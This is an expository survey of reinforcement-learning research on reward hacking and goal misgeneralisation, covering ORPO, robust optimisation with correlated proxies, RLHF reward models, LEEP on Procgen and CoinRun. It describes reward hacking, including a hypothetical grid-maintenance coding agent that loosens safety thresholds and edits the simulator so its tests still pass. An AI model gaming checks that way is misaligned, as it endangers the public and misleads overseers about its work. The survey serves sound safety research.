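Tests of ORPO covered the traffic and glucose simulators and three other environments. In a simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy omits the political damage caused by the policy's decisions. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The fifth environment is RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward.

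The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy only | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
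| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |

Optimising the proxy alone lowered the true reward below the base policy's in all five environments, but adding the occupancy penalty raised it above the base policy's in every one. The action penalty also prevented the collapse, but in the pandemic and glucose simulators it left the policy roughly where it had started.

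How much the penalty leaves on the table varies. In the traffic and glucose simulators, the policy with the occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic simulator it achieved 11%. Good behaviour there may lie far from the base policy, in places where the proxy has no support. (In the tomato gridworld it even beat the policy trained on the true reward, which evidently had not found the best behaviour.)

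The figures overstate how well every method with a penalty would perform in practice, because each one uses the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who lacks the true reward cannot choose the strength that way. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the occupancy and χ² penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so the exact choice matters less for them.

### Training against every correlated reward

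*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* starts from the same definition, but also requires the policy to do as well as it can under the worst possible true reward. Many true rewards are possible because the designer knows only that the correlation is r. The lava robot also planned for the worst case, but its candidate rewards were drawn from a posterior, whereas here the correlation alone defines them.

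The worst case has an exact formula. On the base policy's steps, the rescaled true reward must equal r times the rescaled proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. An adversary may choose the remainder freely and will make it lowest where the new policy goes more often than the base policy. The resulting change in true reward, again in standard deviations, is

worst case = r z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²)

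For the robot that always takes route B, the new formula gives a lower bound of −17.5 on the change, while the bound behind ORPO gives −44. The actual change is −6.6. The new bound is tighter because some reward in the set attains it.

The max-min method and ORPO's bound certify the same policies, because both formulas are positive exactly when z exceeds √(1 − r²) × √χ². They rank policies differently, including those that neither can certify.

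A variant assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with nonnegative weights. The adversary can then choose only the weights, which rules out rewards that no designer would hold. The designer can also see from the worst-case weights which feature the policy is most likely to sacrifice.

The experiments used the same five environments. The general method had the best worst-case return over all correlated rewards, followed by the linear variant. Under linear rewards, the linear variant did better than the general method. Both remained competitive with ORPO on the true reward. Another test, on the traffic and pandemic simulators, evaluated the policies on 1,000 randomly drawn linear rewards at each of several correlations. The general method had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations.

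Part of the improvement came simply from training the classifier better. In the original ORPO, the classifier received only a few updates per round and underestimated how unusual some steps were, so the policy still visited places that the base policy rarely or never reached. With a better-trained classifier, ORPO's policy spent much less time in those places and did better in the worst case.

The linear variant did worse when the true reward depended on features it lacked. The pandemic proxy, for instance, has terms for infections, lockdown strictness and abrupt changes, but none for political cost, which has a large weight in the true reward. The paper concludes that the linear variant's advantage shrinks when the assumed features are wrong. The general method's performance hardly fell. As with the colour feature in inverse reward design, caution about the weights does not help when the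 feature that matters is missing from the model.

The results are least informative about states the base policy never visits. The correlation does not limit how low the adversary can set the reward in these states, so the worst case is minus infinity. The evaluation excludes trajectories that contain such states and separately reports how much time each policy spends in them. The classifier found none in the pandemic and glucose simulators, but according to the paper, it may have missed them.

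The theory also requires r to be the proxy's real correlation with the true reward, but the experimenters chose it by trying several values in each environment and keeping the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. This gave 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose. The method avoids using the true reward, but the chosen value may be higher than the real correlation, in which case the guarantee fails.

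### Reward models for language

In RLHF, people usually judge answers from the base policy. As optimisation continues, the language model produces text that the base policy would almost never write, and the reward model still has to score it.

In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, both the KL and the χ² penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty. The difference in results between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), so it is weak evidence that χ² gives better answers. The χ² runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07.

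The "true" reward here is only another model. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the comparison with a policy trained on it because they found that a policy could hack the larger model too, given enough optimisation. The scores therefore show that the small model's ratings differ from those of a more robust model, but not how people would have rated the answers. If both models overrate some strange kind of text, these scores would not show it.

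*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* repeated the test with a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter reference model, and added an ensemble of reward models. The ensemble improved only a little on the base policy and had a lower worst-case return than the max-min policy. An ensemble can be combined with a limit on occupancy, since the ensemble improves the proxy and the limit restricts where the policy relies on it.

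### Learned rewards in unseen scenes

The environment and the policy can also change together. In *RoboScape-R*, Tang, Shang and colleagues (2025) compare four ways of rewarding a simulated robot arm, both in scenes used to train the learned components and in new scenes. They built 80 scenes from 20 objects, 2 containers and 2 tables, and set aside a fifth of the scenes for testing.

The rule-based reward is a hand-written function of the simulator's physical state, such as the positions of objects. The other three use learned models:

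- The proxy-based reward comes from a small separate network that looks at camera images.
- The embedding-based reward comes from an output added to a video-prediction model and fitted to hand-written reward labels.
- The world-model reward uses a model that predicts video from a written instruction. Before the task starts, the model generates a picture of the finished task, and the robot earns reward as its camera image comes to resemble the picture. It earns a further reward of 1 when a second model predicts that the task is done.

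Tang and colleagues plotted all four rewards along a successful pick-and-place attempt in an unseen scene. The rule-based and world-model rewards still tracked progress. The embedding-based reward did worse, and the proxy-based reward did worst. They attribute the proxy-based reward's result to its network never having been trained on the new scene. The rule-based reward has an advantage because it uses an object's position in the same way whether the object is a garlic bulb or a pepper.

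One successful attempt in a new scene can show that a reward function assigns too little reward to success there, but not whether it assigns high reward to failure, which is the error an optimiser would exploit.

Their success rates cover more attempts but measure something different. The figures below are for OpenVLA, a large pretrained robot policy. They compare training in the ordinary simulator, using its rule-based reward, with training inside the world model.

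| Task | Simulator, seen scene | Simulator, unseen scene | World model, seen scene | World model, unseen scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 92.5% | 54.5% | 95.5% | 84.1% |
| Push | 97.7% | 93.0% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Pull | 89.1% | 39.6% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Move to target | 92.5% | 41.5% | 94.6% | 82.1% |

The rule-based reward worked in new scenes, but policies trained on it often failed there. These policies had practised in only one scene, while those trained with the world model had practised in many, and Tang and colleagues attribute the difference in performance to this. The table therefore does not separate the effect of the reward from the effect of more varied training.

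It is also unclear how new the test scenes were. The main text describes unseen objects as well as new combinations of familiar ones, but the supplement describes only new combinations, such as a lemon that had always gone on a plate and now goes in a bowl. New combinations should be much easier for a reward model than unseen objects.

If the same model family supplies both the images and the reward, a policy trained inside a world model may learn actions that succeed only in the model's predictions, a risk that training in the simulator avoids. Tang and colleagues measured success in the physical simulator, where such actions would have lowered their scores. They acknowledge that the method assumes an accurate world model and that predictions remain stable for only about 300 frames. The tests therefore cover short tasks, which give errors little time to accumulate.

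### Proxies fixed before the agent knows its world

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines the limiting case in which an agent knows its environment completely and finds the best possible policy for its proxy reward. It considers rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about.

Its example is a coding agent that maintains the software for a power grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. As with the blocked on-ramps, the agent reaches this untested state only because it is competent, since nobody would accept an incompetent agent's code.

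The main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward that a proxy must contain if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

bits required ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

A result counts as catastrophic if its average true reward is below V†. V̄ is the average true reward when the agent optimises the best reward chosen without any information about the designer's wishes, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. D is the KL divergence between two coin tosses with these probabilities of heads, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. An outcome's attainability is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring it about, and p is the highest attainability of any outcome.

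The factor 1/p appears because the designer does not know which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer has to identify about a million safe outcomes before at least one is likely to be attainable.

The result rests on strong assumptions. Given the true reward, the proxy must be independent of the environment, so the theorem does not cover a designer who watches the agent and revises the reward. The true reward must be independent of which outcomes are attainable. The rewards of different outcomes must also be independent, so knowing that flooding one town is bad gives no information about flooding another. A second theorem relaxes the last assumption by sorting outcomes into groups that each share one reward, with rewards independent between groups. In this version, p is the attainability of the most attainable group.

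Whether the bound is prohibitively large depends on its inputs. With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p = one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which is small for a modern training set. The paper argues for far larger numbers, because fully specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

Grouping outcomes could weaken that argument more than the paper suggests. If one group contains every outcome in which the agent leaves things as they are, and the agent can nearly always do that, then p is close to 1 and the factor of a million disappears. The paper argues that generalisation would not help much if all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same environments, but leaving things as they are produces a different detailed outcome in each environment. The strength of the argument therefore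 depends on whether safe outcomes form a few broad groups that a designer can identify, or are so scattered that each needs its own description.

A third theorem supports limiting optimisation. However few bits the designer can provide, there is a proxy within that limit that, when optimised weakly enough, does better on average than the best policy chosen without any information, provided that the uninformed policies are not all equally good. The theorem does not show that the designer's own proxy has this property. Its penalty keeps the agent close to uninformed behaviour, much as ORPO keeps it close to a base policy.

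The paper also suggests letting the agent keep learning what people want while it works, which would violate the assumption that the proxy is fixed. Its theorems do not cover the common case where developers train a policy by reinforcement learning and then freeze it. A frozen policy no longer optimises any reward, so its behaviour in a new state depends on what it learned in training, even if the reward function would have been right for that state.

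## Procgen games: a test level the agent cannot identify

Researchers often use Procgen, a set of 16 video games from OpenAI that generate their own levels, to test whether a policy can act in new states without further training. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes how the generator varies the layout, the artwork, and where and when objects appear. An agent therefore can't finish a new level by repeating the moves that solved an old one.

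The agent sees the screen as a 64 × 64 pixel image and chooses among 15 actions. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard test. In easy mode, the agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, and in hard mode on 500 levels for 200 million steps. Researchers then test it on levels drawn from the game's full range. In all 16 games, leading algorithms do significantly worse on the test levels than on the training levels.

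The training and test levels come from the same generator. In image classification, the classifier that does best on the training images is usually a good choice for new images from the same source. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that choosing a policy this way can fail in reinforcement learning.

### How a new level hides a variable

In one of their examples, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn the maps of its training zoos by heart, so the map always works in those zoos and training favours using it. If the robot reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it should look through the windows in a new zoo, but it never had a reason to do so in training.

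The agent trains on a limited number of levels. Many different MDPs, each a complete version of the game with all its levels, fit what happened on the training levels but differ on the others. For example, they might differ in which enclosure an unfamiliar map marks. Given the training data D, Bayes' rule assigns each MDP M a probability P(M | D), just as it assigned probabilities to Rob's candidate rewards.

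At test time, the agent acts in one of these MDPs for the whole episode, but it can't see which one. It still sees the whole screen, but doesn't know which rule connects the picture to the consequences of its actions.

The identity of the MDP is therefore a hidden variable. The full state is the pair (M, s), and the agent observes only s. This makes the problem a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, even though the game itself hides nothing. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP, because what is hidden is something the agent has failed to learn. They prove that

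expected test return of π = average over M from P(M | D) of J(π, M)

where J(π, M) is the return of policy π in M. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is thus also the best policy for the test. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but it assumes that the true MDP was drawn from the agent's prior. If the prior excludes the true MDP, the result gives no guarantee.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies the epistemic POMDP to agents that learn from recorded experience, and contrasts it with meta-RL, where an agent prepares for a distribution of tasks. In meta-RL, the tasks themselves vary, so the agent remains uncertain about its next task however much it has learned. The epistemic POMDP assumes one true MDP, which the agent is uncertain about only because it lacks data.

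### Cat or dog

Suppose an agent has to name the animal in a picture and may keep guessing until it is right. Each wrong guess gives a reward of −1, and a correct guess gives 0 and ends the episode. For a new picture, based on the agent's training data, the probability is 0.6 that the answer is "cat" and 0.4 that it is "dog". The table compares three policies with a limit of 20 guesses.

| Policy | Return if cat | Return if dog | Average return |
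|---|---|---|---|
| Always "cat" | 0 | −20 | −8 |
| "Cat" first, then "dog" | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |
| Random, 55% "cat" and 45% "dog" | −0.8 | −1.2 | −1.0 |

The first policy fails in 40% of cases, and without the limit it would keep guessing forever. The second needs at most two guesses. If the agent had only one guess, as in ordinary image classification, always saying "cat" would be the best policy.

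To switch, the agent has to remember its failed guess. Ghosh and colleagues show that the best policy without memory, the third in the table, is to guess at random with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4. An agent without memory has to give "dog" a reasonable chance, because otherwise it will make many wrong guesses when the picture shows a dog.

Training gives the agent no reason to learn either strategy. Once it has memorised the training pictures, its first guess is always right, so a policy that would switch after a mistake earns the same reward as one that wouldn't.

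More exploration does not solve this. Ghosh and colleagues trained an agent on 10,000 pictures of clothing with ten possible labels, using DQN, an algorithm that learns the value of each action. They gave it the outcome of every possible guess on every training picture, including the wrong ones. But after a wrong guess on a memorised picture, the best next guess is still the memorised label, so the agent learns that a failed guess should not change what it does next.

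They compared this plain DQN agent with two others. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the labels in order, from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the DQN agent did worst on new ones.

### Randomness where the agent is unsure

Procgen's transitions are deterministic, so a memoryless agent that always takes the same action in the same state can get stuck. If it walks into a wall and the screen does not change, it will keep walking into the wall. Many algorithms already encourage some randomness by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading its probability over several actions.

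Ghosh and colleagues prove that a bonus of this kind can fail badly, because it ignores what the agent is unsure about. In their example, the agent moves down a tree of left-or-right choices to find a goal at either the far left or the far right, and returns to the top if it misses. The best memoryless policy picks a direction at random at the top and then keeps going that way, which gives each attempt a 50% chance of success. With ten choices, a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each of the last nine reduces that to 19%. An agent that chooses at random every time has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

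A policy that is optimal in nearly all the plausible MDPs can still do worse on average than random behaviour. In the paper's example, an action earns +1 per step in most of the MDPs but −c in a fraction ε of them. If ε is 1% and c is 200, the average is 0.99 − 2, or about −1 per step. An agent that chooses at random, taking this action half the time and otherwise doing nothing, loses half as much.

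### Four linked policies

LEEP, the algorithm that Ghosh and colleagues propose, trains several policies on different selections of levels and makes them less certain where they disagree. In the Procgen tests, it used four policies and worked as follows:

1. Draw four sets of levels at random from the training levels, with replacement. A level may appear several times in one set and not at all in another. Each set stands for one plausible MDP.
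2. Train one policy on each set with PPO, a widely used RL algorithm.
3. Combine the policies. In each state, give every action the highest probability that any of the four policies gives it, and rescale the results to add up to 1.
4. Penalise each policy for differing from the combined one. The penalty is α times the KL divergence between them, with α = 1.

The algorithm repeats the last three steps throughout training, and the agent then plays the test levels with the combined policy.

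If each set has 200 draws from 200 levels, it will contain about 127 different levels and miss about 73. On a level that only the first policy has trained on, that policy may always go left, while the other three each choose left or right with equal probability. The combined policy then goes left with a probability of 2/3, and the first policy receives a penalty of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, for its certainty. This discourages policies from relying on levels they have memorised. Where all four policies agree, there is no penalty, and the agent can act decisively.

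A theorem supports this design. If the penalty is heavy enough, the policies that maximise average return minus the penalty combine into an optimal policy for the approximate epistemic POMDP that the four sets define. The required weight grows with 1/(1 − γ)² and is about 3,500 for γ = 0.99, four policies and rewards of at most 1. The theorem uses the square root of the KL divergence, so this weight is not directly comparable with the α of 1 in the experiments, and the guarantee does not cover the algorithm as it was run there.

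### The Procgen results

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four games, Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball, in easy mode, with 200 training levels per game. They chose these games because earlier work had found a large gap between training and test performance in them. The main baseline was PPO with an entropy bonus. LEEP's four policies together used the same number of environment steps as the single PPO policy.

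The learning curves show scores averaged over five random seeds. LEEP earned significantly higher test returns than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish the test returns were about equal, though LEEP's varied less between seeds. LEEP had a smaller gap between training and test returns in all four games.

With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this decline. The result fits the argument about memorisation, since an agent that makes a wrong move with near certainty does worse than one that moves at random.

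Further comparisons on Maze and Heist show which parts of LEEP mattered:

- Four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so the benefit did not come only from having an ensemble.
- Averaging the four policies' probabilities also did worse than taking the maximum. If three policies go left with a probability of 0.9 and the fourth goes right with 0.9, averaging gives right a probability of 0.3, while LEEP's rule gives it 0.5.
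- Distral, a similar method designed for learning several tasks at once, learned the training levels faster but did not improve test performance as LEEP did.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on only four of the 16 games. They chose α by a search on Maze, so the results on Heist and Dodgeball are better evidence than the result on Maze that the method works on a new game. They acknowledge that a handful of sampled MDPs is a crude approximation to the posterior. LEEP's policies have no memory, so the agent can hesitate between two routes but can't rule one out after trying it.

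### Uncertain dynamics and uncertain rewards

The posterior P(M | D) covers both transitions and rewards. In the picture task, the two are linked because the hidden label determines both which guess ends the episode and which guess receives no penalty.

Ghosh and colleagues also give an example in which only the rewards are uncertain. The agent is equally likely to be in either of two MDPs. In one, action 1 gives a reward of +1 and action 2 gives −2. In the other, these rewards are swapped. A third action gives 0 in both. Either of the first two actions averages −0.5 per step, so a memoryless agent should always take the third, although it isn't the best action in either MDP. If the agent could see and remember its rewards, it could try action 1 once and then earn +1 on every later step.

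To learn at test time, an agent needs some sign of the reward. In the formal definition, the agent observes only the state, but the picture-naming agent knows that it guessed wrong because the episode continues. If Rob crosses lava and gets no sign of how that affected his reward, he learns nothing for the next trip, and if the lava destroys him, he can't use what he learned.

The epistemic POMDP also gives an agent no general reason to be cautious. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* calls it "ambiguity-neutral" because it maximises the average over the plausible MDPs. With Rob's three candidate weights for lava, its best policy is therefore to cross, as it was for the robot that maximised its average return.

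LEEP's success on Procgen is therefore mainly evidence about uncertain levels, not about a reward that might be wrong, because the agents were trained and tested on the game's own reward. Like an ensemble of reward models, the four policies can share a mistake. If the coin is in the same place in every training level, as in the CoinRun experiments, they can all learn to go to that place instead of to the coin.

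### Reachable and unreachable states

LEEP helps an agent that has misread a new level. Another approach is to train the agent to misread fewer levels. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem and distinguishes two kinds of test level in environments where the agent can observe everything that matters.

A state is reachable if some policy could encounter it during training, even if the agent never did. A test level is reachable if it starts in a reachable state. Four Rooms, for example, is a gridworld whose rooms are joined by doorways. A test level that differs from a training level only in the agent's starting position is reachable, but one with a new arrangement of doorways is not, because the agent can't move the doorways.

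An agent that acted optimally in every reachable state would solve every reachable test level, even if it had only memorised what to do in each state. Memorising isn't enough on unreachable levels. For example, a lava cell on the training map is reachable even if the robot avoided it, but if the training map had no lava, lava on a new map is unreachable.

Weltevrede and colleagues illustrate the difference with a cross-shaped path on a 5 × 5 grid. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the centre. In each of the four training levels, it starts at the end of a different arm, and the background is blue, green, red or magenta. The test levels have the same starting positions but a white background, so they are unreachable.

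Each arm is two cells long, so an agent that always takes the shortest route visits two cells per level before reaching the centre. In these eight states across the four training levels, the background colour alone determines the right move. If the blue level starts at the top, the agent can learn "blue means down" without using its own position. Agents trained with PPO solved all four training levels but did not reliably solve the white levels.

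The training levels also have 24 other states, which the agent can reach by stepping from the end of one arm directly to the end of the next. It doesn't need any of them to solve its level. But if it also trains in them, it learns that the right move on a blue background may be up, down, left or right, so colour no longer predicts the move. The agent's position still does, and it works just as well on a white background. Weltevrede and colleagues compare this to data augmentation, in which developers add altered copies of training images, such as the same scene in a different colour, so that a model learns to ignore the difference.

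### Exploring without learning wrong values

The extra states help less if the agent learns the wrong values for them. Many algorithms estimate an action's value partly from the estimated value of the next state. An exploring agent often enters a state once and leaves by an action its policy would not take, so these estimates can stay inaccurate for a long time. The network may fit the wrong values by learning a new false pattern, such as one that combines colour and position.

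Weltevrede and colleagues trained a DQN agent on 200 Four Rooms levels and tested it on 200 unreachable levels. Adding random moves to the agent's training data slightly improved its test performance but made its value estimates less accurate.

Their own method, Explore-Go, begins each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. It keeps these steps out of the main agent's training data and treats the state where they end as the start of the episode. The agent therefore practises solving the level from more states.

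In the cross-shaped grid, Explore-Go with up to eight exploratory steps performed significantly better than PPO on white backgrounds. In Four Rooms, it improved the test performance of both DQN and PPO, although its agents trained on less data for the same number of environment steps. Another method, which kept exploring throughout training, covered more of the possible states and actions but had less accurate value estimates and did worse on the test levels. Adding the exploratory steps back into Explore-Go's training data also increased its value errors and worsened its test performance.

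These comparisons suggest that both variety and accuracy matter, but Weltevrede and colleagues say they have not fully isolated the trade-off between them. Most of their tasks involve reaching a particular state. Results on simulated robots were mixed. There was a clear gain on one task when the agent learned from images, but at most a slight gain when it received the robot's physical state directly.

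The method also relies on the reward being correct in the extra states. This is easy to check in the cross-shaped grid, where only the centre earns a reward. In other environments, the designer may have checked the reward only along the usual routes.

### Remembering less

The best policy for an epistemic POMDP generally needs memory, but a detailed memory can prevent generalisation. If an agent bases its actions on everything it has seen and done, an episode longer than any in training will contain histories that are new to it. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) analyses agents that instead sort histories into a small number of abstract states and treat all histories in the same state alike.

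The main example is based on the children's game of hot and cold. An agent moves on an infinite grid and is told only whether its last move took it closer to the goal ("warm") or farther away ("cold"). It trains from starting points within three steps of the goal and is tested from much farther away. Eight abstract states, one for each direction of movement, are enough for it to do well, so it doesn't need to know its position.

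In May 2026, Mustakim and Lehnert proved an upper bound on the regret of such an agent on the test task:

regret ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × sum over two policies of [e_r + d_r + (γ/2) V_max (e_p + d_p)]

The errors e_r and e_p measure how much the rewards and transitions of the abstract states differ from those of the histories they group together. The terms d_r and d_p measure how much the rewards and transitions of the abstract states differ between training and testing. V_max is the highest possible return. The two policies are the best one for the test and the one the agent learned. For each policy, the bound weights each error by how often that policy encounters it in testing.

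The theorem assumes that only the starting states change, so the rules, rewards and observations stay the same. It also assumes that there are finitely many actions, observations and abstract states, that someone has already chosen the grouping, and that the learned policy is optimal for the abstract version of the training task.

A second result shows how the number of abstract states, S, affects the bound after T training steps. Larger values of S reduce the errors from grouping histories together, but they also make the agent more likely to enter an abstract state it hasn't learned about. The bound represents this risk by

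(S − 1)/(T + S − 1)

With 1,000 training steps, this is 0.7% for 8 abstract states and 50% for 1,000 abstract states. An intermediate number of abstract states is therefore best.

This result also assumes that the agent's estimates are accurate to within ε for the abstract states it has observed, though they may be arbitrary for the rest. It further assumes that the frequencies with which the agent visits the abstract states, in training and in testing, are drawn uniformly at random from all possible sets of frequencies. Real tasks may not behave like this, so the formula is better evidence for the general shape of the trade-off than for any particular number of states.

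The game of hot and cold shows the same pattern. Mustakim and Lehnert gave the agent a memory of its last few moves and observations and started it 50 steps from the goal. It made far more mistakes with a memory of one or two steps than with four, but beyond four steps the mistakes increased again. With these longer memories, most mistakes occurred when the agent's recent history was missing from its table of training histories and it had to move at random. Mustakim and Lehnert built the table by listing the possible histories instead of training an agent, so a shortage of training data did not cause the gaps.

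A small memory does not help if training leaves out something the agent needs. In another example, a sign at the start shows whether the goal is to the agent's left or right. An agent that trains on both signs and remembers only the sign can find the goal from any distance. An agent that has only started to the left of the goal has never seen the sign that points left, so it fails when it starts to the right of it.

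A designer also cannot always tell from the training data whether a grouping is good. Mustakim and Lehnert leave open how an agent should learn one, and the errors in their bound depend on what happens in testing. If Rob's abstract states do not distinguish lava from dirt, the resulting reward error e_r is 0 on every map without lava.

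## CoinRun: a correct reward and a wrong learned goal

CoinRun is a simple platform game. In the version described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The level ends when the character hits an obstacle or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

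An agent trained on enough generated levels plays new ones almost perfectly, but the coin is at the right-hand end in those too. In 2021, Langosco and colleagues tested what such an agent does when the coin is somewhere else. Their experiment, published in 2022, has become a standard example of goal misgeneralisation.

### Moving the coin

The agents trained with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. Each agent chose its actions from the current image alone. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. The coin always lay next to the wall at the end of the level in training, but in the test levels it lay at a random place that the character could reach.

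In the test levels, the agent still got past obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the trained agent's success rate needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and compared the trained agent with a scripted player that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, and the scripted player in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level, the coin was in plain view behind the trained agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

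Langosco and colleagues used another baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agent touched the coin somewhat more often than this, even though it had trained only with coins at the end of the level, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behaviour.

### A few levels with a misplaced coin

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of the training levels made the agents miss it much less often in the test, and larger percentages reduced the misses further.

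Very little reward was at stake in those few levels. If an agent that ignores the coin still collects it in 59% of the random levels, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test, it misses it in 41%. With 2% of such levels in training, ignoring the coin costs only about 0.8% of the available reward, yet this was enough to change what the agent learned. (In mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for the share below which such levels stop helping, as the next section describes.)

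Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment in 2022 and found that an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level could also find coins anywhere else in the level.

### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues found the same kind of failure in three other games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the mouse did better as the region grew, but it continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

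In a second type of maze, the reward was a yellow line at a random position, so location was no guide. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, which means it followed colour and not shape. Nothing in training favoured either, so the choice came from the algorithm's inductive bias. (Later experiments with object mazes try to predict such choices from the training history.)

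In the last game, the agent collected keys and used each key to open one chest. Only opening chests earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. It sometimes tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of the screen. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys because it came across them more often than it earned a reward.

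### Why the reward is not at fault

CoinRun's reward function gives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, wherever it is, and the designer wants the agent to reach the coin in the test levels too. An agent that runs past the coin therefore gets a low score on the same reward it trained on. When the reward function is wrong, bad behaviour scores well, as with the traffic policy that parked cars on the on-ramps.

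As with the robot trained on lava-free maps, rewriting the reward function would not have helped, because in the training levels a reward for getting the coin and a reward for reaching the end would arrive at practically the same moment. If the designer made a mistake, it was in choosing training levels that left the task ambiguous, not in specifying the reward.

### A goal or a habit of running right

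The agent may have learned only to press right and to jump when something is in the way, in which case "goal" may seem too strong a word for this behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation by comparing two explanations of what the agent does. Under one, it is a goal-directed agent that acts to maximise some reward R. Under the other, it is a "device", a fixed rule d that maps observations to actions. Each explanation gives a trajectory τ a probability:

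P(τ | agent) = sum over R of P(τ | R) × P(R)

P(τ | device) = sum over d of P(τ | d) × P(d)

A policy has misgeneralised its goal if its test reward is low and its trajectories are, on average, more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. If its test reward is low but the device explanation fits better, the policy has lost its ability to act sensibly.

They tried the definition on a 20 × 20 gridworld. The possible goals were the accessible squares, and the devices were rules that set the direction based on the type of cell straight ahead. The table shows four scripted behaviours. A lower score means the explanation fits better.

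| Behaviour | Score as agent | Score as device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The definition classifies these clear cases correctly. Langosco and colleagues did not do the required calculation for CoinRun, and they acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

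On flat ground, the definition could even favour a habit over a goal as the explanation. Suppose a character walks right along an empty corridor of 20 cells. It can move in four directions, so a quarter of the simple rules make it go right whenever the cell ahead is empty. Only one of the 20 possible goals is at the far end. If all rules are equally likely beforehand, and so are all goals, the walk is about five times as probable if the character follows a rule (the device explanation) as if it pursues a goal. Whether the CoinRun agent counts as having a goal would therefore depend on how it handles obstacles and on how complicated a rule can be and still count as a habit.

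Another test supports part of the objection. Langosco and colleagues changed the end wall so that the character could pass through it. If the agent had learned to go to the wall, it should have stopped there, but it went through all 114 times it reached the wall. "Move right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "get to the end of the level", and moving in a direction is less like pursuing a goal than heading for a particular place is.

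The agent's network did not contain a single consistent goal either. PPO trains two outputs: an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward and is used in training to judge those actions. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. Across 950 images, the critic's predictions were much higher near the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run through the permeable wall, the prediction peaked just before the character reached it.

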